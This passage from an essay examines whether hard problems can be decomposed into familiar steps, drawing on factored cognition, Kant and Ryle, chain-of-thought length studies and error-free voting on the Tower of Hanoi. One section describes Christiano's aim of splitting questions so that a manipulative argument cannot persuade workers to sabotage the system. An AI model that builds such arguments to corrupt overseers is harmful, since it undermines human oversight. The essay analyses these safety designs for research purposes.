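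Their analysis separates the solver's errors from those of the composition rule. Let ρ be the share of composed answers that are wrong, and ε the share with at least one wrong sub-answer. Let ξ be the share that would be wrong even if every sub-answer were right. Correcting the sub-answers can make a difference only where at least one of them was wrong, so ρ and ξ can differ by at most ε:

ξ − ε ≤ ρ ≤ ξ + ε.

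With a perfect solver, ε is zero and ρ equals ξ, so improving the solver cannot remove the composition rule's errors. In the first round of training on addition, with numbers of up to 9 digits, 60.9 per cent of the joined sums were wrong, and 60.8 per cent would have been wrong even with perfect sub-answers. In the last round, with numbers of up to 23 digits, these figures rose to 83.5 and 83.3 per cent because longer numbers have more boundaries for a carry to cross.

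Shin and colleagues found three ways the method can fail, one of which is invalid composition. For addition, they could deal with it by discarding every example in which a carry crossed a boundary. This filter raised the final model's average accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits from 33.5 to 93.7 per cent, and its accuracy at 23 digits from 11 to 80 per cent.

The filtered model could also solve sums in which a carry would have crossed a boundary, although its composed examples contained none. The researchers suggest that it had learned to carry within blocks and applied this at other positions. When they had the original model add the blocks of each test sum and joined the results, only 23.2 per cent of the answers were right. So a system can learn from the cases where a flawed rule works and outperform that rule. This supports the proposal, but the result depended on a filter that removed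 exactly the cases where the rule fails, which the researchers could write because people have understood carrying for centuries.

Filtering can also leave gaps. In one task, the goal was to find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string, and the rule was to cut the string in two and take the longer of the two halves' longest runs. The rule fails for 01111 and 11200, where the longest run on either side has four digits but the joined string contains six 1s in a row. The filter rejected strings in which a run crossed the cut, so the composed examples never included a run longer than those in the original short strings. Average accuracy on strings of 11 to 83 digits reached 97.6 per cent. But accuracy was close to zero, with or without the filter, on runs that crossed the middle of the string and were three digits longer than any run on either side. Shin and colleagues call this limited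 supervision coverage. Such runs are rare, so average accuracy can be high despite these failures.

The method can also fail because the solver is weak. On a task of finding routes through a row of connected rooms, a model that initially solved 99.4 per cent of single rooms ended up solving an average of 80.9 per cent of rows of 2 to 13 rooms. A model that initially solved 79.9 per cent of single rooms ended up at 19.4 per cent. The composition rule was valid throughout, so a better rule would not have helped.

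### When the choice affects only the cost

Premise 3 has little force for the task with the rooms and for a large class of similar tasks. Shin and colleagues also trained a model to write short programs that pass text through a series of commands, for example one that takes the first five lines of a file and then sorts them. The order of the commands matters, but the instruction already fixes it. If there are three commands, the model can write the first two together and add the third, or write the first and add the other two, and the program is the same. In the first round, 91 per cent of the composed programs were correct, compared with 8 per cent of those the model wrote in one go. The errors in the composed programs all came from wrong commands, not from the way the rule joined them.

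In such cases, the choice of decomposition can still greatly change the amount of work. Multiplying three matrices gives the same product whether one starts with the first two or the last two. If the matrices measure 10 by 1,000, 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000, starting with the first two takes 200,000 multiplications of single numbers by the ordinary method, compared with 20 million when starting with the last two. A fallible solver may also make fewer mistakes with one split than with another. But if the sub-answers are correct, the choice can't change the result.

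A wrong step doesn't always settle the answer either. Shin and colleagues asked models questions such as what year the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The model first names the person (George III) and then gives the year (1820). At the last step, it sees the original question as well as its earlier answers, so it can ignore an earlier answer that looks wrong. For the largest model, on questions with four steps, 37 per cent of all composed answers were correct even though at least one step didn't match the reference answer. Some of these mismatches may have been only differences in wording. Still, the answer depends less on the decomposition when the composition rule lets the solver look at the whole problem again than when it binds the solver to its earlier answers.

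A decomposition is valid if correct sub-answers always lead to the correct answer. If a problem has only one correct answer, two valid decompositions with correct sub-answers must agree. So when two reasonable decompositions with correct sub-answers disagree, at least one is invalid, and choosing between them means finding out which. This is easy for the sum, because two four-digit numbers can't add up to more than 20,000, so 33105 must be wrong. An engineer who decomposes the risks of a new type of reactor also has a question with a correct answer, but may have no way to test the decomposition until something fails.

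The case of the three judges raises a different difficulty. Each judge has a view, but it is far from clear that the court has one until somebody chooses a voting procedure. A tribunal that has to assign responsibility for a new kind of harm may be in the same position. If so, choosing a decomposition is part of deciding what the answer should be, and the tribunal has no existing answer to test that choice against.

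## Whether the choice can be broken into familiar steps in its turn

Premise 5 is that choosing a decomposition does not itself reduce to familiar steps. But people ask "How should I approach this?" about all sorts of problems, and the question seems easy to split up. One can recall similar problems, list how the new one differs from them, try a split that worked before, and check the result. For the failed rains, one assistant could look up how countries have dealt with oil spills, factory accidents and crop failures, and another could list the differences. If each of these jobs is familiar, a defender of the proposal can say that the choice consists of familiar steps.

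Ought's taxonomy includes an example of this, in which a worker has to find out how many dimes would fill a bathtub. She asks for the volume of a dime, and then for a few different ways to approach the task. She gets five approaches, asks other workers to apply each one, and receives five results. The example ends there. If the results differ, she still has to pick one, though for a bathtub she can rule some out. A tub that holds 200 litres has room for fewer than 590,000 dimes of 0.34 cubic centimetres each, so she can reject a result of ten million.

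Ought also describes *meta-execution*, which extends this idea. Ordinarily, a worker looks at a question and decides what to do next. Under meta-execution, the system turns that decision into a new task, "What action should we take in context #1?", and gives it to a group of workers. The pointer #1 hides the details of the problem until a worker asks to see some of them. A worker who has seen only a few details could be working on any of many problems, so her step may be familiar even if the problem is strange. But as Ought notes, the delegation still ends with a human, and that human has to decide which details to look at.

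In a later progress report, Ought describes how its engineer Derek Elkins taught a question-answering system to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny notation that can express any computer program. After he worked through two short expressions by hand, the system could reuse his recorded steps on every other expression without his help. A small stock of familiar steps is therefore enough to carry out any program, but somebody has to write the program first. In the same report, Ought suggests letting the system choose which open question to work on next, and predicts that such meta-reasoning will be critical to both the promise and the challenge of factored cognition.

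### Descartes, Leibniz and Pólya

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes resolved to divide each difficulty into as many parts as were possible and necessary to solve it better. Gottfried Leibniz complained that this rule was of little use while the art of dividing remained unexplained. He added that a beginner who chose unsuitable parts might make the problem harder.

The mathematician George Pólya tried to supply some of the missing art in *How to Solve It* (1945) by offering questions that a student can ask about almost any problem, such as what the unknown is, whether she knows a related problem, and whether she can keep part of the condition and drop the rest. One of his examples is to draw a square inside a given triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. If she drops the requirement that the fourth corner lie on a side, she can easily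 draw many squares that meet the other requirements. The fourth corners of these squares all lie on a straight line through one end of the base. The required square has its fourth corner where this line meets the remaining side.

A student using Pólya's question still has to choose which requirement to drop, but there are only a few, so she can try them in turn. Harder problems offer many more options. Alan Schoenfeld, who taught problem-solving to university students, argued in *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985) that advice like "solve an easier related problem" covers many different strategies. Students who have learned them all still need to decide which one to use and when to give up on it. Pólya's questions improve on Descartes's rule, but Leibniz could have objected to them for the same reason.

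### A regress of choices

The objector can turn that complaint into an argument that the choice never reduces to familiar steps:

- (a) To choose a decomposition well, a system must follow a method for choosing, such as copying the closest precedent.
- (b) Several such methods are available, and they can recommend different decompositions.
- (c) So the system must first choose a method, and choose it well.
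- (d) Choosing a method well also requires following a method, so the same problem comes up again.

If all of this is right, the system never reaches its first sub-question. In the case of the rains, copying the closest precedent might lead to workers' insurance, and relying on the most settled law would probably lead to liability. A rule for choosing between these two methods would also have alternatives.

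Ought came across a practical version of this difficulty. If no worker sees the whole computation, it may go wrong even though each worker acts sensibly. Ought suggests letting workers inspect a record of everything the system has done. But understanding such a large record is also a hard problem, which the workers would have to split up. The system might therefore already have to be good at decomposition to find out why its decompositions fail.

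People do get started on new problems, so something in the argument must be false, at least for them. It is most likely the assumption that choosing well always requires following a method.

Immanuel Kant argues in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), that using a rule requires judgment, the ability to tell whether a case falls under the rule. Logic cannot give general instructions for judgment, because those instructions would be another rule, which would again take judgment to apply. A physician, a judge or a ruler can know many excellent rules, even well enough to teach them, and still make mistakes in applying them. Kant concludes that judgment is a talent that "can be practised only, and cannot be taught".

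This shows that no rulebook can contain everything a person needs to use it, but it leaves open whether an imitator could acquire judgment. Kant thinks that examples sharpen judgment, and that a learned person may stumble just for lack of examples and practice. Demonstrations are examples, so this supports learning by imitation. But he also thinks that examples seldom fit a rule exactly, and that relying on them gets people used to applying rules as formulas without grasping the principle. He doubts that schooling can make up for a missing natural talent for judgment. He was writing about people, and whether a neural network can acquire that talent from examples is an empirical question.

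In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used a regress argument against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that to act intelligently is to consult a rule and then follow it. A person can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly. If consulting it intelligently required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

Philosophers disagree about exactly how the argument works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions. In the simplest one, every action uses knowledge of how to do it, that knowledge consists of knowing some fact, and using a fact requires contemplating it. Since contemplating is also an action, it requires contemplating another fact, and so on. The usual reply is that people can use a fact without deciding to contemplate it, as a driver does when she knows the light ahead is red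 and brakes.

A later version, which the encyclopedia credits to Weatherson (2017), is closer to the choice of a decomposition. Someone who knows many maxims may act intelligently by applying the right one to her situation. She needn't do this on purpose, but she can do it well or badly, so it seems to require further know-how. The example of the driver doesn't refute this version, which applies to anything people do intelligently, intentionally or not.

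Ryle also adapted a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that one follows from the other. The teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more premises of the same kind doesn't help. Ryle took this to show that knowing a rule of inference means being able to use it. The same is true of a composition rule. In the builder's case, one could write "if the contract was valid and the work fell short, he must pay" underneath the two sub-answers, but somebody would still have to draw the conclusion.

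So Ryle gives a good reason to reject (a). It can't be true that a method comes before every good choice. But his argument leaves open whether people choose well when a problem is very strange, and whether an imitator could learn to choose as they do.

### Stopping at a disposition

The regress can stop at a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way without first choosing to. An experienced lawyer who reads a file may begin by asking who was at fault. An imitator trained on lawyers could produce the same opening question as a single step. If the demonstrations contain thousands of opening questions, asking one is a familiar kind of step. The regress therefore does not prove premise 5.

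It is less clear how much a disposition explains. Jason Stanley defends the view Ryle attacked. He argues that automatic mechanisms can select the relevant knowledge, so no further intelligent act is needed. In *Problems with Intellectualism*, Ellen Fridland replies that such mechanisms cannot help his view adequately explain skilled action. Julia Tanney makes a broader objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026). She agrees that following rules ends in trained ways of acting, but objects that if a hidden mental mechanism is supposed to explain how someone succeeds in picking the right rule, the mechanism's own success is just as mysterious.

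A similar complaint applies to a network that always starts with fault. Its disposition stops the regress but is no reason to think that fault is the right place to start. In ordinary cases there is a reason, because judges, opponents and clients have corrected the lawyers for years whenever they began in the wrong place. Nobody has been corrected that way on a case like the rains. The objector should therefore claim that the choice's familiarity is little evidence that it is right, instead of claiming that the choice can't be a familiar step.

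### Christiano's hope for a base of simple questions

Christiano hoped to build a system in which no one needs to see the whole problem. His main concern was security. A clever argument might persuade a normally cooperative person to sabotage the work, and ten copies of that person would all fall for it. But if a group could break every question into parts too simple to contain such an argument, the group would be harder to corrupt than any of its members. For this to work, the parts must be simpler than the whole, and the splitting must continue until the remaining questions are safe.

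To say what "simpler" means, Christiano imagined a procedure that generates questions at random. The *complexity* of a question Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that the procedure produces Q. Rare questions are complex and common ones are simple. Half of the time, the procedure first generates a question and then picks one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If every question has *N* sub-questions and each is equally likely to be picked, then a sub-question Q′ satisfies

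µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2*N*,

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to Q′. So Q′ is simpler than any one of them that makes up less than 1/(2*N*) of the sum. With 16 sub-questions per question, the limit is 1/32. If 100 equally likely questions lead to Q′, it is at least 3.1 times as probable as each of them. If only 10 do, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is simpler at all.

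Christiano gives the question of when an event happened as an example of a suitable sub-question. It comes up both in asking whether the event helped cause the Great Depression and in asking whether the event was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

Some of the questions involved in choosing a decomposition are familiar. The question of whether courts have dealt with a similar harm before comes up in thousands of disputes. But the question of whether a state that sprays particles should pay only when its neighbour's rains fail comes up almost nowhere else. One could instead ask the more general question of whether payment should depend on harm occurring, which is common in law and insurance. Somebody must then apply the general answer to the rains, and that takes what Kant called judgment.

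Christiano did not think he had found the right definition of complexity. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These figures correspond to complexities of about 27 and 100 bits, so he would want the base to consist of questions near 27 bits.

A decomposition can be bad even if it is built from safe questions. Christiano gives the example of a group that first asks what the user wants, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question looks harmless, but together they may set off the kind of optimisation that the group was trying to avoid. He thought that whoever splits the problem would need to know which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that good sense alone would not be enough.

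He also conceded that some abilities don't break into smaller steps. In an example he credits to the researcher Wei Dai, someone has learned to translate from many pairs of sentences and can use that knowledge only by translating. Christiano would split the task up anyway, so that no translator saw the whole sentence, and accept a worse translation. After enough rounds of this, the system might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He hoped it could still become arbitrarily good at reasoning and relearn the rest from data.

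Choosing a decomposition may depend on this sort of ability. A lawyer's sense of where to begin may come from having read the entire file, and she may be unable to say what in it prompted her. If so, cutting the work into very small steps could remove the disposition that was supposed to stop the regress. Christiano's alternative was an explicit set of basic reasoning steps that people understand. He thought that if his method worked well, there was about a 50 per cent chance that it would rest on such a set, and otherwise it would rest on a messier one learned from humans.

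### When the necessary concept is missing

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought asked Christiano how a system would split up a command whose words it doesn't know, such as "Gyre a farbled bleg". According to *Amplification Discussion Notes*, Christiano suggested first asking what the command means, and then asking about each word, the grammar and any idioms. The system could propose definitions and check how well they matched the way people use the words. This is a sensible way to split up the command, and it would also work for most sentences in a foreign language.

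For more abstract concepts, Christiano proposed searching through many candidates and keeping one with the desired properties. A system that needed the idea of an elegant proof could look for a concept that gives high scores to successful lines of inquiry. It would also check what else it would infer from calling a proof elegant. Stuhlmüller wondered how well this would work if the system lacked even the concepts of proof and inquiry and had to learn them the same way. He noted that examples don't help much to settle this, because any example people can discuss involves concepts they already know well.

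Eliezer Yudkowsky found an example, though people understand it only in hindsight. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagines copies of an agent that knows arithmetic and can learn algebra within a day, but each copy runs for only one day. He asks how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives. He chose this method because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough to someone who didn't know calculus. The copies could follow instructions for running a more intelligent program, but then only the program would understand the method.

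Christiano replied that this was a disagreement about whether intellectual work can be decomposed, and hoped to settle it by experiment on simpler tasks. In the comments, he discussed a similar case with a reader who thought that working out how to copy a human mind onto a computer would take the equivalent of at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, really couldn't match this. He suggested that they could consider several approaches, test each against the known constraints, and build models by comparing hypotheses with observations. He allowed that problems that needed unusual creativity, or concepts that people have to handle intuitively, might be different.

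The reader accepted that scientists with a week each could probably do it, but doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could. A newcomer with a week can spend a day or two learning what others have found and still have time to add something. Nobody could learn enough in ten minutes, so the knowledge would have to exist in pieces that no single scientist understood.

The activities on Christiano's list are familiar, but they are so general that they would suit almost any scientific problem and give little help in thinking of second derivatives. Somebody still has to propose an approach worth testing, and the reader argued that this requires time to understand the problem. Trying every possible approach would remove the need for insight, but the work required would grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

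### Simon against Rittel and Webber

Two papers from 1973 disagree about how far ordinary methods can go when nobody has stated the problem clearly. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon considers an architect designing a house. The architect starts without a full list of requirements or options, but he knows roughly what order to work in, and each decision reminds him of more requirements. Choosing large windows, for example, might make him think about heating, and heating about the budget. At any moment he is working on a small and fairly clear problem, although the whole remains unclear. Simon saw no need for a special kind of thinking here, but he warned that a designer who works on the parts one at a time may neglect how they affect one another and later have to undo some of the work.

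In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argue that social planning is different. They contrast its "wicked" problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or a chess puzzle. Poverty, one of their examples, may stem from the national economy, people's skills, or their health, and anyone who decides which of these is the problem has largely decided what to do about it. They conclude that formulating a wicked problem *is* the problem. Planners also can't try solutions until one works, because a motorway through a city changes the city permanently, and there is no final test of whether building it was right.

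The dispute is partly about what counts as progress. Simon explains how a person gets from one sub-question to the next without seeing the whole structure, and an imitator might well learn to do this from records of architects at work. Rittel and Webber worry that a person can keep making this kind of progress on the wrong problem.

### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black published a puzzle about a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The question is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Most people start by laying dominoes in their heads or on paper. They keep failing, but there are far too many arrangements to try them all. The complete board, for comparison, has 12,988,816 coverings.

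Asking instead how many squares of each colour remain leads to a short proof that the dominoes cannot cover the board. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, so a covering would need equal numbers of each. The two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other. Anyone who can count the squares can follow this proof, but most people take a long time to think of counting the colours separately.

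In *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Simon gave people the puzzle on several versions of the board. The squares were blank on one version, coloured as usual on another, and labelled on others with the alternating words "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People had the most trouble with the blank board and the least with the "bread" and "butter" board. Colours are easy to ignore because they are normal on a chessboard, whereas "bread" and "butter" are unexpected there and obviously form pairs. One graduate student worked on the puzzle for 18 hours without solving it.

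People who found the answer sooner tended to notice what stayed the same from one failure to the next, such as the two leftover squares always having the same colour. Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a useful way to represent a problem by the same processes they use to search for a solution.

These results count in Simon's favour and against premise 5. Looking for what several failures have in common is a familiar step, and it can lead people to a question they had not thought of asking. But the experimenters had partly helped the people whose boards had words on them, since the labels already marked the feature that mattered. People given a blank board have to think of colouring the squares themselves.

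Rittel and Webber would call the puzzle tame, because it has an exact statement and a proof settles it. Yet nearly all of its difficulty lies in finding the right formulation, so that kind of difficulty doesn't separate wicked problems from tame ones. It matters more whether failures are quick to produce and easy to see. A failed covering takes a minute and leaves two squares visibly uncovered. Someone who treats the rains as a question of liability reaches a verdict, but nothing in the result shows that the problem needed to be split differently.

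Even a clear failure may not reveal a better way to break up a problem. In 1556 the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia noticed that Pacioli's rule for dividing the stake in an unfinished game gives all of it to a player who leads by one round to none, however many rounds remain. Trying an extreme case is a familiar step, and it was enough to discredit the rule. Tartaglia offered his own rule, but he thought the question was more for judges than for mathematicians and that people would find grounds to dispute any answer. Pascal and Fermat solved the problem in 1654.

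## Smaller, more familiar steps against longer, less familiar chains

Premise 6 is that making the steps smaller moves the novelty into the chain without removing it. This is easiest to test at the extreme, where the steps are so small that anyone can learn them in a minute.

A NAND gate takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 if both are 1 and otherwise 1. Engineers can build the logic of any digital computer out of such gates, so an imitator that has learned the gate's four cases can carry out any finite computation, one gate at a time. As with Ought's lambda calculus, somebody still has to write the program, which here is a diagram of which results go into which gate. The imitator could also carry out a disastrous plan using the same four cases, so the familiarity of the steps is no reason to trust the result.

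Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that any task a language model performs already has such a decomposition, into the basic operations of the chips it runs on. They hope that many tasks also have one between those operations and the whole problem, with steps that still make sense in words.

Exhaustive search needs only a very short program. To find a proof, a machine can write out every string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and check whether each is a valid proof, so nobody has to think of a lemma. However, if the shortest proof has 100 symbols from an alphabet of 20, it is one of about 10¹³⁰ strings of that length. A machine that had checked a billion billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵. Search also requires a way to recognise the right answer, which mathematicians have for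 proofs but nobody has for the failed rains.

So the objector is right about the extreme case. Familiar steps can solve any computable problem, but only with a program that contains the novelty or with more time than anyone has.

### Counting the chains

Between the extremes, one can count how many chains there are to choose from. If a chain has *n* steps and each step can be any of *k* kinds, there are *kⁿ* possible chains, and picking one takes

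*n* log₂ *k* bits,

where a bit is a choice between two options. The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They suppose that the demonstrations record a million solved problems, all at the same granularity.

| Steps in the chain | Kinds of step | Possible chains | Bits | Average examples of each kind | Chains on record, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 27 | 6,000 | 1 in 125 |
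| 10 | 50 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 56 | 200,000 | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 30 | 10 | 10³⁰ | 100 | 3 million | 1 in 10²⁴ |

As the steps get smaller, the imitator has more examples of each kind of step but has seen a smaller share of the possible chains, as premise 6 predicts.

This count can exaggerate the difficulty, though. Suppose each of the 500 large steps is a fixed sequence of ten small ones. A three-step solution then becomes a chain of 30 small steps, but someone who knows the sequences can still pick it out with 27 bits. The other 73 bits are for ruling out chains that don't consist of known sequences, and they matter only if the imitator has to choose each small step separately.

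The count can also be too low, because it leaves out which earlier results each step uses. A circuit made only of NAND gates has one kind of step, so the formula gives zero bits. But specifying the wiring of 1,000 gates takes about 16,000 bits if each gate's two inputs can come from any earlier results.

The defender has a better reply, which is that an imitator only has to choose the next step, not the whole chain, and what is already on the page may determine that step. Someone adding two 40-digit numbers has never seen that sequence of columns before, but always knows what to do in the next one. If the context forces 27 of the 30 small steps and leaves ten options for each of the other three, only 1,000 chains remain. Choosing among them takes about 10 bits, fewer than choosing the three large steps took.

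How much the context narrows down the next step can partly be measured. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) measured how uncertain an open model with 32 billion parameters was about what came next in written solutions to school mathematics problems. The model was about a tenth as uncertain as it was about ordinary prose. When it had to give the final answer without any working, it was about as uncertain as it was about the prose. But these were correct solutions to a very common type of problem. In a less familiar problem, such as a blank mutilated chessboard, a solver can have plenty of context without any of it suggesting the useful step, which is to count colours.

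The context can also go wrong through *compounding error*, in which an imitator's early mistakes put it in unfamiliar situations, where it makes more. Long demonstrations don't necessarily prevent this. *Through the Valley* (2025) describes small models that learned from 8,000 long worked solutions and then evaluated 400 random arithmetic expressions, each with 5 to 15 operations. Most of the models became much less accurate and wrote much longer answers. One had apparently learned to imitate someone checking their work, often writing "wait" and restating its equations, but it kept making similar arithmetic mistakes, which compounded from step to step.

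### The best number of options for each step

Splitting a problem into smaller steps makes each step easier to get right, but the longer chain gives an imitator more chances to make a mistake, even when every context is familiar. Nadgir and colleagues calculate how to balance these two effects. They treat a problem as a choice among *N* possible answers, one of them correct, and a chain as a series of smaller choices that narrow the answers down. With 4,096 answers, for example, a model could choose among 16 groups, then among 16 subgroups of that group, and then among the 16 answers in that subgroup.

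They begin with the error of a single step that has *m* options. The model has learned the step from *D* examples, and the inputs vary in *d* independent ways, which the researchers call the intrinsic dimension. Two things get worse as the number of options grows:

- Each option has only *D*/*m* examples. In *d* dimensions, the typical distance from a new case to the nearest example with the same answer is proportional to (*D*/*m*)^(−1/*d*), which equals *m*^(1/*d*) *D*^(−1/*d*).
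- The options are packed more closely together. The gap between neighbouring ones shrinks at least as fast as *m*^(−1/*d*), so the model's answer must change more sharply from place to place, at a rate that grows at least as fast as *m*^(1/*d*).

The error is at most the distance multiplied by the rate of change. If the rate is no higher than it has to be, the limit on the error is proportional to

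*m*^(2/*d*) *D*^(−1/*d*).

Now compare a chain with a direct answer. If the steps have *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *mₙ* options and every chain leads to a different answer, then *N* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₙ*. Leaving out the factor for the training data, the error of a direct answer follows a product:

*N*^(2/*d*) = *m*₁^(2/*d*) × *m*₂^(2/*d*) × … × *mₙ*^(2/*d*).

A chain fails if any of its steps fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

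*m*₁^(2/*d*) + *m*₂^(2/*d*) + … + *mₙ*^(2/*d*).

For a fixed product, the sum is smallest when all the steps have the same number of options. There are then ln *N* / ln *m* steps, and the total is

(ln *N* / ln *m*) × *m*^(2/*d*).

This is smallest when (2/*d*) ln *m* = 1. So the best number of options per step is *e*^(*d*/2), and the best number of steps is (2/*d*) ln *N*.

With *N* = 4,096 and *d* = 4, the contribution of each step is simply the square root of its number of options:

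| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

Under the formula, error is lowest with about 4.2 steps of 7.4 options each. Splitting the problem into two equal steps removes three quarters of the error, and anything from three to six equal steps gives about the same error. An uneven split loses most of the benefit. Choosing between 2 options and then among 2,048 gives an error of 46.7, compared with 16 for two equal steps. These figures are relative sizes, not percentages.

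In this theory, smaller steps do not always reduce the error. If the inputs vary in eight dimensions instead of four, the best number of options per step rises to 55, and twelve yes-or-no steps produce a larger error than answering in one step (14.3 against 8). Small problems may not be worth splitting at all. With four dimensions and only eight possible answers, the error is 2.8 for one step and 4.2 for three yes-or-no steps.

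Nadgir and colleagues tested parts of this. When they sorted small photographs into increasing numbers of natural categories, a classifier's error grew roughly as *m*^0.31. When the categories were random, the error hardly changed with their number. The theory assumes that similar cases belong to the same option, and random categories break that assumption. In an artificial logic task, small models did best when every level of the tree had the same number of options, as predicted.

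They also gave two language models five sets of instructions, from "only show important steps" to checking every step twice. On three sets of mathematics problems, error was mostly lowest with chains of middling length, but for the hardest competition problems there was no clear best length. The researchers accept that these tests don't prove an optimal length exists.

For premise 6, the theory's limits matter more than how well it fits photographs. The theory assumes that the tree of choices is given and that a model only has to choose a path through it. Nadgir and colleagues exclude errors that come from learning the tree, and cases where the model can't identify which next steps are plausible. They also assume that each problem has one correct answer and that every step has the same ample number of examples.

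An unprecedented problem may break the last assumption at just one point. In the chain of four steps with eight options each, every step contributes 2.8 to the error. If one step is the unfamiliar choice and has a ten-thousandth as many examples as the others, then with four dimensions its error is ten times as large, and the total rises from 11.3 to 36.8. Changing the granularity of the other three steps can reduce their error because they have plenty of examples. However finely they are divided, though, the total stays above 28 because the unfamiliar step alone contributes that much.

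### The best length in practice

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, found in existing models, controlled experiments and a theoretical model that accuracy rises as the chain gets longer, and then falls. The best length increases with the difficulty of the task and decreases with the ability of the model. An outside summary, Papernotes' *When more is less*, gives best lengths of 11 and 10 steps for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and of 3 and 4 steps for models with 32 and 72 billion. According to the summary, harder tasks are best split into steps that are harder as well as more numerous.

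If the best step size depends on who is doing the work, the steps that suit a human demonstrator may be too small for one imitator and too large for another. The final version, *When More Is Less*, notes a mismatch with current practice, in which supervised training often reuses the same worked solutions.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that more capable models need fewer steps because a larger model picks up more of the ways in which the inputs vary, which gives it a higher effective dimension. In the worked example, raising the effective dimension from 4 to 8 halves the best number of steps, from 4.2 to 2.1.

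*Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) separated two of the things that can make a task difficult, its length and its complexity. The researchers chose ten tasks that a simple machine could do by moving between a fixed set of states. To find out whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s, for instance, the machine needs two states (even and odd) and makes five moves, one for each digit. Other tasks included matching brackets and tracking objects that people swap. The researchers could make a task longer by adding moves, or more complex by adding states.

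They ran 15 language models without any instructions about length and sorted the answers by length. Each model was most often right at a particular length. Across the 11 models in their comparison, this best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of moves but only 0.23 with the number of states. The correlation with the number of states varied widely between models, from −0.88 to 0.84.

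Lee and colleagues could also predict the best answer length for new versions of a task and discard answers that were much longer or shorter. This raised the score of one 32-billion-parameter model from 83.8 to 87.5 per cent and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 96.3 to 97.5 per cent, but a weaker model stayed at 55.2 per cent.

Their results don't entirely agree with those of Wu and colleagues. Models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning did best with longer chains than ordinary models did, even though they included some of the most accurate models in the study. The claim that more capable models need shorter chains may therefore hold only among models with similar training.

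Neither finding shows that length itself causes mistakes. Lee and colleagues observed the lengths instead of setting them, and a model may write more because it has already made a mistake. A best length also doesn't confirm one particular theory, since Gan, Hao and Liu (2026) derive it differently in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*. They treat reasoning as a noisy descent towards the nearest correct solution, with less noise in longer chains. The best length is then a compromise between underfitting (capturing too little of a pattern) and overfitting (capturing accidental details as well).

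The gap between 0.80 and 0.23 is the most useful result for premise 6. It suggests that extra steps mostly help a model keep its place in a long procedure. All ten tasks had a definite next state at every point, so the models had little need to choose between different ways of dividing the problem.

### A million steps without a mistake

A long chain of steps can succeed if something catches the mistakes along the way. Meyerson and colleagues showed this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9 per cent of moves right would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵ of finishing without a mistake.

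The researchers made each move a separate task for gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI. For every move, their system collected answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that the right answer comes up with probability *p*, and otherwise always the same wrong one. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion times, so the chance of a perfect run is 99.9 per cent. With *p* = 0.99 and the same lead, the chance is only 34 per cent, but a lead of four votes raises it to 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

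In the actual run, the system required an answer to lead by three votes, and it made every move correctly. One move took 18 votes because the model kept giving wrong answers. In two of the wrong answers that the researchers print, the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. Voting doesn't reliably catch mistakes that the voters share, so the system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or too long. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens (fragments of words) was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes the voting as "stochastic redundancy", since the voters repeat the same random attempt, and their agreement doesn't prove that the step is right.

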